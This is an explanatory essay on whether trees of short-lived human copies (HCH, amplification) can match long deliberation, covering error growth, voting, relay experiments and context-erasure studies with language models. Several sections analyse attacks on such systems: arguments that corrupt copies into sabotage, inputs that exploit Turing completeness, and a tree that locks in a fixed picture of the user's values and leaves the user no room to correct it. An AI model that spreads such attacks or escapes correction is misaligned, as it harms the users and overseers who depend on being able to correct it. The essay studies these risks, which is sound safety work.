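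Total working time doesn't explain why Zhu accepted the team of one-week scientists but expected the team of ten-minute scientists to fail. Counting round the clock, 100,000 one-week scientists work for a total of about 1,900 years, which is 1,900 times as long as the one-year scientist they have to match. Ten million ten-minute scientists work for only about 190 years, but they have to match a scientist who works for a single week, so they have nearly 10,000 times as long. Judged by working time alone, the ten-minute team has the easier task.

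Zhu's reason was the time each copy would need to catch up. A one-week scientist might need "a day or two" to absorb what earlier ones had learned, perhaps over decades or centuries of reasoning, and would have the rest of the week to add to it. Reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, she could get through 120,000 to 240,000 words in that time, about one to three ordinary books. A ten-minute scientist could read 2,500 words if she did nothing else. Zhu compared the copies to medieval alchemists, who could overcome the limits of a lifespan only by distilling what they knew for the next generation, and thought the same constraint would be far more severe at 30 minutes than at 30 years. Zhu was guessing at the exact threshold and was ready to revise it.

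A commenter called Vaniver suspected that even a week might be too short. Vaniver argued that some searches have "wide" state, which includes the searcher's present position, the places she has already tried and her earlier judgments about where to go next. Sometimes this state compresses well. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional needs, keeps its entire state in one table of numbers, so one agent can carry out a step and pass the table to the next. Vaniver thought that the creative problems people care about most in science and engineering probably aren't like this. A scientist might spend the whole week digesting what others had done and then vanish, and her replacement would do the same, so the chain would make no progress however many scientists it had.

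Someone who reads eight hours a day for a week can read 840,000 words. Vaniver's scenario requires the state of the inquiry to be longer than that or much harder to absorb than ordinary prose. Research students often need years to reach the front of their field, which suggests that such states exist. But a student is preparing for a career, while a copy needs only what is relevant to her current step.

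Vaniver also worried about inquiries in which work on one branch bears on another. A player who explores one line of play in a board game may learn something that changes her view of another line. If separate copies explore the two lines and report only to the copy above them, neither learns from the other. Christiano replied that the copy on one line can have the tree work through the other line again as a sub-question. This repeats a lot of work, but he meant only the AI system that learns from the tree to be fast, not the tree itself.

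A copy can recover a branch's contents by rerunning it, but only if the copy knows what to ask about it. For a long-lived thinker, something she worked out months ago may come to mind unprompted because the present problem resembles it.

Christiano proposed distributing wide state in general over a large number of agents, and said that whether this works is an open question. He asked for examples of scientific understanding that short-lived people couldn't divide among themselves. Yudkowsky's earlier example, calculus, didn't persuade him. He argued that people can easily distribute anything they can formalize, and that intuition only reaches quickly what the formal machinery would reach slowly, so a tree with enough time doesn't need it.

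This answer works well for calculus, where a copy who has never seen a derivative can apply a written rule to x³ and another copy can check her work. It is weaker for inquiries that nobody has formalized, such as reflection on what people owe to future generations. Christiano could imagine that many separate weeks of work might not replace a year of continuous work on problems that need unusual creativity, or complex concepts that people have to handle intuitively, but he didn't think mind uploading was such a problem. Philosophical reflection looks more like one of those exceptions than mind uploading does.

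### Skills that nobody can write down

Some knowledge is hard to hand over because its owner can use it but can't inspect it. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, with the example of translation. A bilingual person has learned to translate from seeing many phrases next to their equivalents in another language, but she may be able to access what she learned only by reading a whole sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If each copy of her sees only a fragment of the sentence, none of them can use this skill.

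Christiano proposes to keep dividing tasks anyway, and concedes that "we will lose certain abilities". Translation will get worse, and after enough rounds the system may retain no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

He has also described an artificial case in which the loss is provable. Suppose a person's brain assigns a random 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits, and the only way to learn a string's value is to give her the string at one digit per second. A copy with 15 minutes can take in at most 900 digits. No number of these copies, however they cooperate, can discover the value for a string of 901 digits, because the values for shorter strings carry no information about it. So a larger tree can't always make up for shorter sessions. Real skills aren't random, though, and fragments of a French sentence do provide some clues to its meaning.

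Christiano divided tasks so finely because some texts might turn a copy against her work, and a copy who can receive only a limited set of short messages is easier to protect. He thought that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would be fairly safe and that one of 10³⁰ would not. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calculates that this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English. Copies who read so little can't use notes in any ordinary sense, and nearly everything has to stay behind pointers. Someone could even replace the person with a table that lists a response to every possible input. Saunders concludes that such a system would no longer be learning to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

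A copy who has a day and can read what she likes avoids much of this, because she can take in the whole sentence or the chapter around it. In the 2018 comments, Christiano noted that a scientist may be able to use her training only while she holds an entire hypothesis in her head, and a day is long enough for many hypotheses. So Dai's example is a stronger objection to ten-minute and ten-word copies than to one-day copies.

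One-day copies face a different loss, which matters more for emulating one long-running deliberator. A person who reflected for 20 years would acquire skills that the template human never had. After working through thousands of arguments about future generations, she might sense within minutes that a new one would fail. Her notes could list each argument and her verdict, but she couldn't write down the skill itself if she can use it only by reading an argument and noticing how it strikes her. Every copy would start the day without that skill, and a longer session would help only if it were long enough to learn the skill from scratch.

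Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) considers the extreme case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. Ramanujan once heard a puzzle about a street whose houses are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find that house's number and n.

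The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, since both totals are 20,706. A tree could find this without any insight by giving each of the 451 possible street lengths to a different copy. Ramanujan instead solved the whole class of such puzzles at once with a continued fraction, an expression built from fractions inside fractions. His account of how he did it would be useless as notes for a successor, because he said only that he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and then the answer had come to him.

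Zhu thinks that breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps is enough to check Ramanujan's results, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions that led him to them. A commenter suggested that, to match a machine that reasoned like Ramanujan, the tree would have to take the machine apart, understand why its method works and then reason the same way. The commenter thought this could take far more work than running the machine. The copies emulating the 20-year deliberator have no machine to take apart, because nobody has lived through those 20 years.

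Christiano replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that the copies don't need to inherit such skills if they can learn them. A system that has never encountered French can't be expected to know it. He would ask whether a person who had never trained at a task would still be universal, meaning that enough copies of her could eventually reach any level of sophistication. A tree with access to many French texts and their translations might use them to work out how to translate, even if no copy could do it by instinct.

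Christiano thought this approach might work even for perception. Saunders quotes his description of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in an image she can't see. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and support the claim about ears by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees. If the disagreement narrows to a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. Christiano had played three rounds and believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a tree could classify images by following the same steps in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to cats.

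Three rounds is very little evidence, and the honest debater, unlike the tree, could see the whole image and recognised the cat before she began. The game therefore shows that a person can justify a perception in tiny steps once she has had it. Copies who start from the pixels would have to discover which of the many possible lines and angles are worth describing. Christiano suggested elsewhere in the 2018 discussion that a tree could replace a stroke of insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions. But such a search may find a bad solution that fools whoever evaluates it, so the copies would need a very reliable way to tell good solutions from bad ones.

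Even deciding whether the copies have relearned enough is hard. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano calls a system ascription universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation it is compared with, relative to the beliefs of whoever makes the comparison. A judge with a feel for French will find that a tree of restricted copies lacks something she knows, so it fails by her standard. Christiano suggests judging the tree from the viewpoint of someone who also lacks that know-how. But then somebody has to decide whether that poorer viewpoint is good enough, which risks assuming the answer. He thought this was "probably OK" but subtle.

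People can compare the tree's translations with the work of good translators, but they have no such standard for the 20-year deliberator's sense for bad arguments, or for any moral conviction that she couldn't put into words. To relearn her sense from examples, the copies would need arguments already sorted into good and bad, and the only people available to sort them are other copies, who also lack that sense.

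## How errors grow over many hand-overs

Copies also make ordinary mistakes. One may drop a "not" while summarising an argument, and her successor, who never saw the original, has no reason to suspect it. Suppose each hand-over goes wrong with probability p and nobody corrects the errors. The chance that n hand-overs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this is about 37% when n = 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 when n = 10,000. Zhu's slowest reasoner needs 730 billion hand-overs. To have an even chance of completing them all without error, the copies could fail only about once in a trillion hand-overs.

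Branching makes errors more likely when a copy needs every reply to be right. If she relies on ten replies, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 10%. With a hundred replies, it is 63%.

One entrant raised a version of this problem in the comments on Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest offering $10,000 for the best arguments that his approach was doomed. The entrant was worried about successive rounds of training, but the same mathematics applies to hand-overs. A chain with no fixed length can succeed only if the error rates shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, which rules out any constant rate, however small. Rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on would work, because they add up to no more than 2%.

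Christiano agreed with the basic point but thought that only some errors matter this much. He replied that a system can guess wrongly about what its user wants, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible because of it. Faulty notes are acceptable in the same way if later copies can correct them. Suppose a copy who receives faulty notes has probability r of finding and fixing the fault. Over a long chain, the chance that the notes are faulty then settles at p/(p + r). With p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that is about 9%. With r = 0, every fault is permanent, and the first formula applies again. So the length of an inquiry matters much less than whether the copies can recognise a fault.

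### Voting among copies of one person

Another remedy is to have three copies attempt each step separately and take the majority answer. If each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Over 1,000 steps, this raises the chance of getting every step right from 1 in 23,000 to 74%.

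The Condorcet jury theorem extends this to larger groups choosing between two options. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) summarises it, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong.

Voting does little to correct errors when the voters are copies of one person who have all read the same notes. Unless something random enters the process, they will write the same answer word for word, so three votes are no more reliable than one. Letting the copies roll dice would help with lapses of attention but not with misconceptions they share. Suppose the error rate is 1%, and nine-tenths of the errors come from notes that would mislead the template human whenever she read them. Voting would then reduce the error rate only to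 about 0.9%.

On questions that most copies get wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of falling for a fallacy, a majority of three will fall for it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Even identical people can provide some variety by working on different things. Christiano has suggested asking about random variants of a question, with many details changed, so that no single wording decides the answer. Copies can also divide up the same problem differently. Ought's example split 351 × 5019 by breaking up 351. A separate group could break up 5019 instead and add 351 × 5000, which is 1,755,000, to 351 × 19, which is 6,669. Both routes give 1,761,669, and a slip on one is unlikely to produce the same wrong total as a slip on the other. A dedicated checker can test the total without multiplying. Since 351 is divisible by 9, the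 product must be too, and it is, because its digits add up to 36.

These methods work well against slips but less well against a mistaken belief that the template human already holds, since she may bring it to every version of the question and to the checking.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposes to address occasional failures through reliability amplification, which means combining agents who usually behave well into a group that does so more reliably. He gives the example of a person who feels an overwhelming urge to destroy everything on one day in a million, and hopes that a group could reduce this to one day in a billion. Over an inquiry of 730 billion days, that would reduce the number of such days from 730,000 to 730.

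In the simplest version, three agents discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and each marks the proposals she approves of. The group then chooses at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being bad. The method fails if two or more are bad, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the two good agents can't tell her proposal from a good one, the group will adopt it a third of the time, so the failure rate is still about 1%, the same as for a single agent. If they can reduce the chance of adopting her proposal to one in ten, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.3%, and they can repeat the procedure to lower it further.

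Combining agents' answers is harder than voting on the answer to a sum, because good answers can differ. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no procedure can get the failure rate below 1%.

On long tasks, three agents may each choose a sensible first step from a different plan. Once the group takes one of those steps, it depends on the agent whose plan it was, because the others don't know how to continue. Christiano concluded that the agents would have to agree on a joint plan that any of them could continue. For copies, this means writing notes that all three accept and understand, which leaves less time for the problem.

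Reliability amplification also needs agents of similar ability, since a much cleverer bad agent could outmanoeuvre the rest. HCH meets this condition by definition. Christiano thought that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful system out of weak agents.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked over a very long chain at least once. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle among more than a million short calls to a language model. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write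 out a whole solution, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues had each call make a single move. The call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed procedure. If the smallest disk had not just moved, the model had to move it to the next peg in a fixed order. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move with a different disk. With two disks, for example, the small disk goes to the middle peg, the large one to the last peg, and then the small one on top of it. Each call passed only its move and the resulting position to the next call, which needed no other information about the earlier moves, even after a million of them.

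For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a call errs with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the wrong answer wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, made an error roughly once in a thousand moves. At that rate, a wrong answer would win about one in a billion rounds of voting, giving the full solution a 99.9% chance of being free of errors. Requiring a lead of only two votes would have reduced this chance to about 35%, and without voting it would have been practically zero. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

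Three votes for each of 1,048,575 moves come to more than 3.1 million calls. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. A task with a billion steps would cost about 1,500 times as much as one with a million. Asking each call for several moves at once would cost far more, because whole sequences of moves would then have to match, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the sequence's length. A cheaper model was a better choice than the one most accurate per move, and Meyerson and colleagues estimated that it saved thousands of dollars.

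The errors were not entirely independent. When the researchers included long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The model's answers tended to ramble when its reasoning became confused, and one repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The system therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and generated another, which removed some of the shared errors.

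Move 10,241 still took 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg held disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Sample answers for the two wrong candidates both mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. They wrote the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers. If they had written the same position, their votes would have counted together against the right move. The researchers suggest rewording the question to make such shared mistakes less likely.

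Their method works if the right answer is reasonably likely and no wrong answer is more likely. The puzzle easily met these conditions because the researchers supplied the strategy and every position had one correct next move. They distinguish execution, which means following a plan, from insight, which means coming up with one, and the million-step run tested only execution. In a smaller experiment, the model also proposed and voted on ways to break up multiplication problems. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, though anyone can check these answers with a calculator.

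A copy reflecting on what people owe to future generations has no single correct next move. Two copies who both continue the argument well will write different paragraphs, so somebody has to judge whether they agree. Unlike a list of disks, the notes may leave out something important. A bad step in the argument may also look like an insight to everyone who reads it, in which case r, the chance that a later copy finds the fault, could be close to zero.

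### Notes that persuade every reader

Some notes mislead because they are persuasive. Christiano notes that if a clever argument convinces one copy to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies will convince all ten. He uses "attack" to mean any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. An attack may arrive in the original question, or a copy may come across one by chance. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that, in either case, the first copy corrupted can try to spread the attack to the others.

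The copies could also create such arguments by accident. If they look through thousands of arguments and keep those they find most convincing, they will keep some that are sound and some that exploit a weakness in the template human's judgment. The more arguments they look through, the more likely they are to find one that exploits her worst weakness.

Even without a search, some ideas last longer than others because copies like passing them on. Suppose each copy keeps a dull but important caveat in her notes with probability 99%, and a memorable slogan with probability 99.9%. After 1,000 hand-overs, the slogan has a 37% chance of surviving, and the caveat has a 1 in 23,000 chance. Each copy's slight preference for the slogan is enough to produce this gap, even if the slogan is false.

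In a tree, an idea can also multiply. If each copy who reads it passes it on to 1.1 others on average, one mention becomes about 14,000 after a hundred rounds. If each passes it on to only 0.9 others on average, the idea will almost certainly have died out by then. A chain letter spreads like this because it includes a reason to copy it. Christiano feared that more elaborate patterns might emerge and pursue their own goals, against the wishes of the person the tree is supposed to help. He thought the problem was probably solvable, but he found it confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing.

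### Keeping attacks out of sight

Christiano uses "security amplification" to mean combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He plans to do this by breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. To measure simplicity, he imagines the template human picking questions at random by whatever method she likes. The complexity of a question is −log₂ of the probability that she picks it, so a question with a one-in-a-million chance has complexity of about 20 bits. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity k. If the copies can answer every question using only pieces with complexity below k, none of them will see an attack.

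Sub-questions tend to be simpler than the questions they come from because the same sub-question can come from many different questions. For example, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. In Christiano's rough calculation, if every question has 16 sub-questions, each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about the original. He was sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity and hoped somebody would find a better one.

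He also proposed testing how easily a careful person falls for simple attacks. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds could try about 2 million in a year. He guessed that deliberately searching for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a test equivalent to 100 million random questions seemed feasible.

The method for breaking questions down is meta-execution, which uses pointers, like those in strong HCH, to keep each copy from seeing the whole input. Each copy decides only the next step in working out what the system should do.

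In Christiano's example, the template human fails badly whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In weak HCH, any copy who receives a sentence containing the phrase will fail. In meta-execution, one copy learns only that there is a sentence with a list of words [x]. Other copies each look at one word and answer questions about it, and another copy uses their answers to work out that the sentence asserts that something has property [y]. The tree can therefore use the sentence's meaning without anyone reading the phrase. To cause a failure, an attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by choosing their wording partly at random.

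Persuasive arguments are harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to evaluate them. Copies can ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and other copies can review the record of those answers and ask whether it should have convinced anyone. Christiano saw that a bad argument might pass every such review, however many levels the tree had. That would defeat the method, but he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as bad, since at every level the person would endorse her reasons for accepting it. The same difficulty arises with J = R^J, where an answer that survives another round of consultation may still be wrong.

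Christiano later added that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

### When every copy behaves well and the tree does not

A commenter called eric_langlois won $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for an objection to this plan. Like other trees with pointers, meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning it can run any program. An attacker could therefore encode a program in an input, and the tree might run it and return whatever output the attacker chose, even though no copy ever saw anything that could corrupt her.

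A particular tree might not respond to inputs in this way, but eric_langlois expected that any tree useful enough to answer general questions would. Software often gains this ability by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of such cases, notes that attackers can often use the accidental computer inside a program to attack the rest of it. One of eric_langlois's examples is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker can't add any code but can partly control the order in which existing pieces run. That is often enough to build any program out of harmless parts. In a tree, these parts would be the copies' honest replies, and the copies could carry out a harmful program without knowing it, just as they did when adding 1 to 1011.

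William Saunders also argued that the tree's designers might have to accept that it is Turing complete and hope that harmful inputs are rare or hard to find. He added that showing each copy less makes it harder for the tree to detect such inputs, so protecting the copies this way may make the whole tree less secure.

Christiano described the objection as an "intuition pump" for why security amplification is probably harder than people might think. He didn't reply to it in the thread. Elsewhere, he accepts that a group can go wrong even if every member cooperates, and gives a simpler example. One copy asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but together they produce a plan that pursues a fixed description of the user's values and leaves the user no room to correct it.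 Christiano thought that good sense alone would not prevent this. The person would have to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and he was counting on theoretical progress to provide that understanding.

The risk of corruption depends on how far an input can determine which computation the tree performs. Turing completeness doesn't by itself make corruption likely. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any computation, but she doesn't run every program a stranger hands her. A copy who reads the whole input may notice that the request is strange, but she may also be persuaded by it. Both are unlikely if she reads only ten words. Copies who continue a philosophical inquiry have to read enough to follow the argument, so persuasion is the greater danger for them.

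## Tests with people and language models that pass work on

Whether short-lived workers can take over an inquiry they did not start is partly an empirical question. In the 2018 comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post, Christiano saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up a task like designing Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Yudkowsky had picked this example because he knew of no metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it. Christiano thought people could divide such work into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors", and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years.

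He didn't expect complete demonstrations on hard tasks. Either machine learning would do part of the work, or the participants would leave parts of the reasoning as stubs. An ordinary person would supply the result of each stub, and the participants would work out the stub in detail only if someone challenged that result.

Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano replied that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. He was referring to work on physics problems, which he considered a step easier than Hessian-free optimization, but he thought enough progress on them would satisfy the spirit of his prediction. The delay had changed his views mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. He invited the reader to check again after another year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

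### Ten minutes on a programming problem

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a test of a human chain that ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematics and a working program. One puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The answer is 190,569,291, which is too many for a person to list.

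Each player had ten minutes. The first saw only the problem, and each later player also received a shared document of notes and the code written so far. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically. Ought had proposed nearly the same chain, with 15 minutes for each worker.

A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one of these problems. The relay players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. At 90 minutes each, one person could have solved 32 in that time, though this comparison is unfair to the relay because its players spread their effort thinly. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so those problems received at most 50 minutes each, and some may have run out of players. Goldhaber and Evans didn't compare the two approaches rigorously. They concluded only that relay is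 probably less efficient with inexperienced players, and thought that practice might help.

Some chains did well. Three attempts were enough to solve a problem called Prize Strings. Thirteen attempts at another problem, A Scoop of Blancmange, produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, which counted as a failure.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about pandigital step numbers. These numbers contain every digit from 0 to 9, and their neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a list of the digits found, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing, so a number like 9876543210, whose only 9 comes first, would seem to have no 9. The mistake was still there when the last player finished.

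In the error formula for chains, r is the chance that a later worker finds and fixes a fault. For this bug, r was very low. Goldhaber and Evans blame the size and complexity of the problem, which made the bug hard to locate in ten minutes. But a small check might have exposed it. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210, so a program that finds none with ten digits must be wrong. A player could have run that check without understanding most of the code, but only if she or an earlier player had thought of it.

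A former player described the experience in the comments. On some problems, the player could quickly understand the work so far and continue it. On others, the player found a ten-page document listing everything people had tried but no clear next step, and a few times spent the whole ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when the notes described a small, self-contained task. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

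Players also invented ways of organising the notes. They put labels in square brackets or struck out old material so the next player could see what to skip. When the document for one problem became messy, some players spent their turns tidying it and writing down next steps. A reader suggested telling every nth player to do only this. The former player replied that people in at least one relay had thought of this themselves and written it into the document.

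More explanation isn't always better, however. Goldhaber and Evans mention an academic experiment in which people could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool. When someone tried to pass on a theory of why a strategy worked, the next person could do worse. The researchers speculated that the theory made her stop experimenting too soon. A copy who inherits a plausible but mistaken account of future generations might also stop investigating too soon.

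The relay's low success rate is weaker evidence about HCH than it seems. The players were different people, so none of them could rely on the next to share her habits or catch her allusions, as copies can. They also had only ten minutes, a lifespan that Zhu already expected to be too short. The organiser thought the relay showed little about the larger question, since the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay does show how the time budget for reading and writing works in practice. Ten minutes was enough for a worker who received a well-defined task, but often too little for one who first had to find out what the task was.

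### One step of an argument at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) limited how much each person could read instead of how long they could work. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false. In the simpler version, quotations from the review supported the claim directly. In the two-level version, quotations supported several subclaims, which supported the main claim. Another expert added quotations that undermined each step.

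Each judge assessed a single step without seeing the full review or the rest of the argument. Some judges saw up to 200 characters of quotations supporting a subclaim and 200 against it, taken from a review that might be 5,000 characters long, and said how likely the subclaim was. Other judges assumed that the subclaims were true and said how likely that made the main claim. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

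The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and used 2,722 judgments, with at least four for each step. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69% of the claims correctly.

That figure depends heavily on the rule for combining judgments, which Ought chose after seeing the data. The rule passed a step if a judgment close to the lowest one for that step was above 23%. When Ought used the median judgment and required 75% instead, accuracy fell to 55%. One-level arguments reached 65% under the rule that worked best for them, and Ought said that the results did not show whether the second level made a significant difference. This matters for HCH because its appeal depends on larger trees doing better than small ones.

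The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Nine false claims passed under one rule that Ought examined closely. In eight of them, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell they were adults, partly because it mentioned that one was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit them into a short quotation.

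Judges also missed gaps when the subclaims sounded close enough to the main claim. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. They didn't establish that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert saw the whole review but could reply only with quotations, and no quotation stated what was missing.

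Twelve true claims failed under the same rule, some because the experts had written poor claims or arguments. Others failed because they depended on the effect of a whole passage. For example, a reviewer may make a film sound good over a paragraph without any one sentence praising it, so no short quotation is enough evidence. Wei Dai's translator has the same problem when she sees only a fragment of a sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help because they would leave room to discuss such nuances.

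The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, which Ought took as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough. Copies of one person would agree far more often, including on their mistakes. The experiment may also have been easier than a typical inquiry. Ought's staff wrote the claims and arguments, under instructions to choose claims that suited two-level arguments, and the claims stayed close to the text. Judges still struggled, which suggests that steps that look simple to someone who has read everything may be hard for someone who hasn't.

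### Language models that erase their working

In one respect, a language model is more like an HCH copy than a relay player is. Each time a program starts the model on a new text, the model is in the same state as before and has no information about the earlier work except what the text contains. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

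Early models made too many mistakes for long chains of steps. EleutherAI, a research group, tested whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do arithmetic in separate steps. It got only 15.4% of even the simplest expressions right when it answered them directly. One wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong, and mistakes became more common as the expressions became more deeply nested. Badly formatted replies also became more common, mostly because of mismatched brackets.

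By 2025, researchers could compare one long context with many short ones on tasks that models solved reliably. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small models to mark their working so that a program could delete it after use. The model writes one marker where a side calculation begins, another where its result begins, and a third when it has finished. The program then deletes the calculation and keeps the result. A copy in HCH likewise sees only the reply to a sub-question. If the result is itself a new question, the model works on that question without the old working, as in a chain.

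One of their tasks was to decide whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A small example is

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

Suppose the model first tries a = true. The second part then requires b to be true and the third requires it to be false, so this fails. The program deletes the steps it took and keeps only the fact that a = true is impossible. The model then tries a = false and finds that b must be true, which gives the answer. With ten variables, there are up to 1,024 combinations to try, but the model needs to keep only its place in the search and the results that still matter.

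A second task added conditions that have to hold for every value of a variable. Yang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reasoning, in which everything the model writes stays in its context. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Variables | Basic formulas, working kept | Basic formulas, working erased | "For every" formulas, working kept | "For every" formulas, working erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
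| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 100 |
| 8 | 63 | 100 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 73 | 100 |

When the program erased the working, the longest text fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507 for the basic formulas with ten variables, and from 151,661 to 649 for the second task. The researchers also used Einstein's puzzle, in which a solver works out from clues who lives in each of five houses, what pet they keep and so on. A tiny model with 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of these puzzles.

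Yang and colleagues also proved that a fixed model of this kind can imitate any Turing machine, as the tree of human copies can. Here a program clears away each finished sub-question. The number of tokens the model writes grows in proportion to the machine's steps, but the longest text it needs at once grows only in proportion to the tape the machine uses. If nothing is erased, the text has to grow with the number of steps.

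These are large gains, but the models never had to judge what to keep. The researchers ran standard algorithms on the problems, recorded each step and trained the models on the records, so the algorithms determined what the models deleted. The million-step puzzle had the same limitation. PENCIL shows that forgetting is harmless, and even helpful, when a known procedure specifies what the next step needs. This doesn't support Christiano's prediction, which was about dividing up work without reducing the workers to parts of a machine.

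*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's deletion rule with a memory outside the context that is similar to the shared memory in strong HCH.

### Keeping only the last few pages

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) left the model to work out what its successor would need. Their method, Delethink, lets a model write up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning (roughly 6,000 words). A program then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the program deletes the older text again. After four hand-overs, the model has written 24,000 tokens but has never had much more than 8,000 in view.

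The model carries over only the last text it wrote, which may break off partway through a line of reasoning. It has to write out any earlier result it still needs before that result is lost. Another method from 2025, InftyThink, has a model summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that the model learns to do this from prepared examples. They instead used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Their model received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so it had to learn from the reward alone what to repeat.

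For comparison, they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model to use 24,000 tokens in one unbroken context. They trained both versions on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The version with hand-overs scored higher on new problems from three competitions. On doctoral-level science questions and programming tasks, which were not part of its training, it matched the other version or did slightly better. A third version, limited to 8,000 tokens in total, scored 5.5% lower, so the model with hand-overs was benefiting from the text it wrote after the first deletion.

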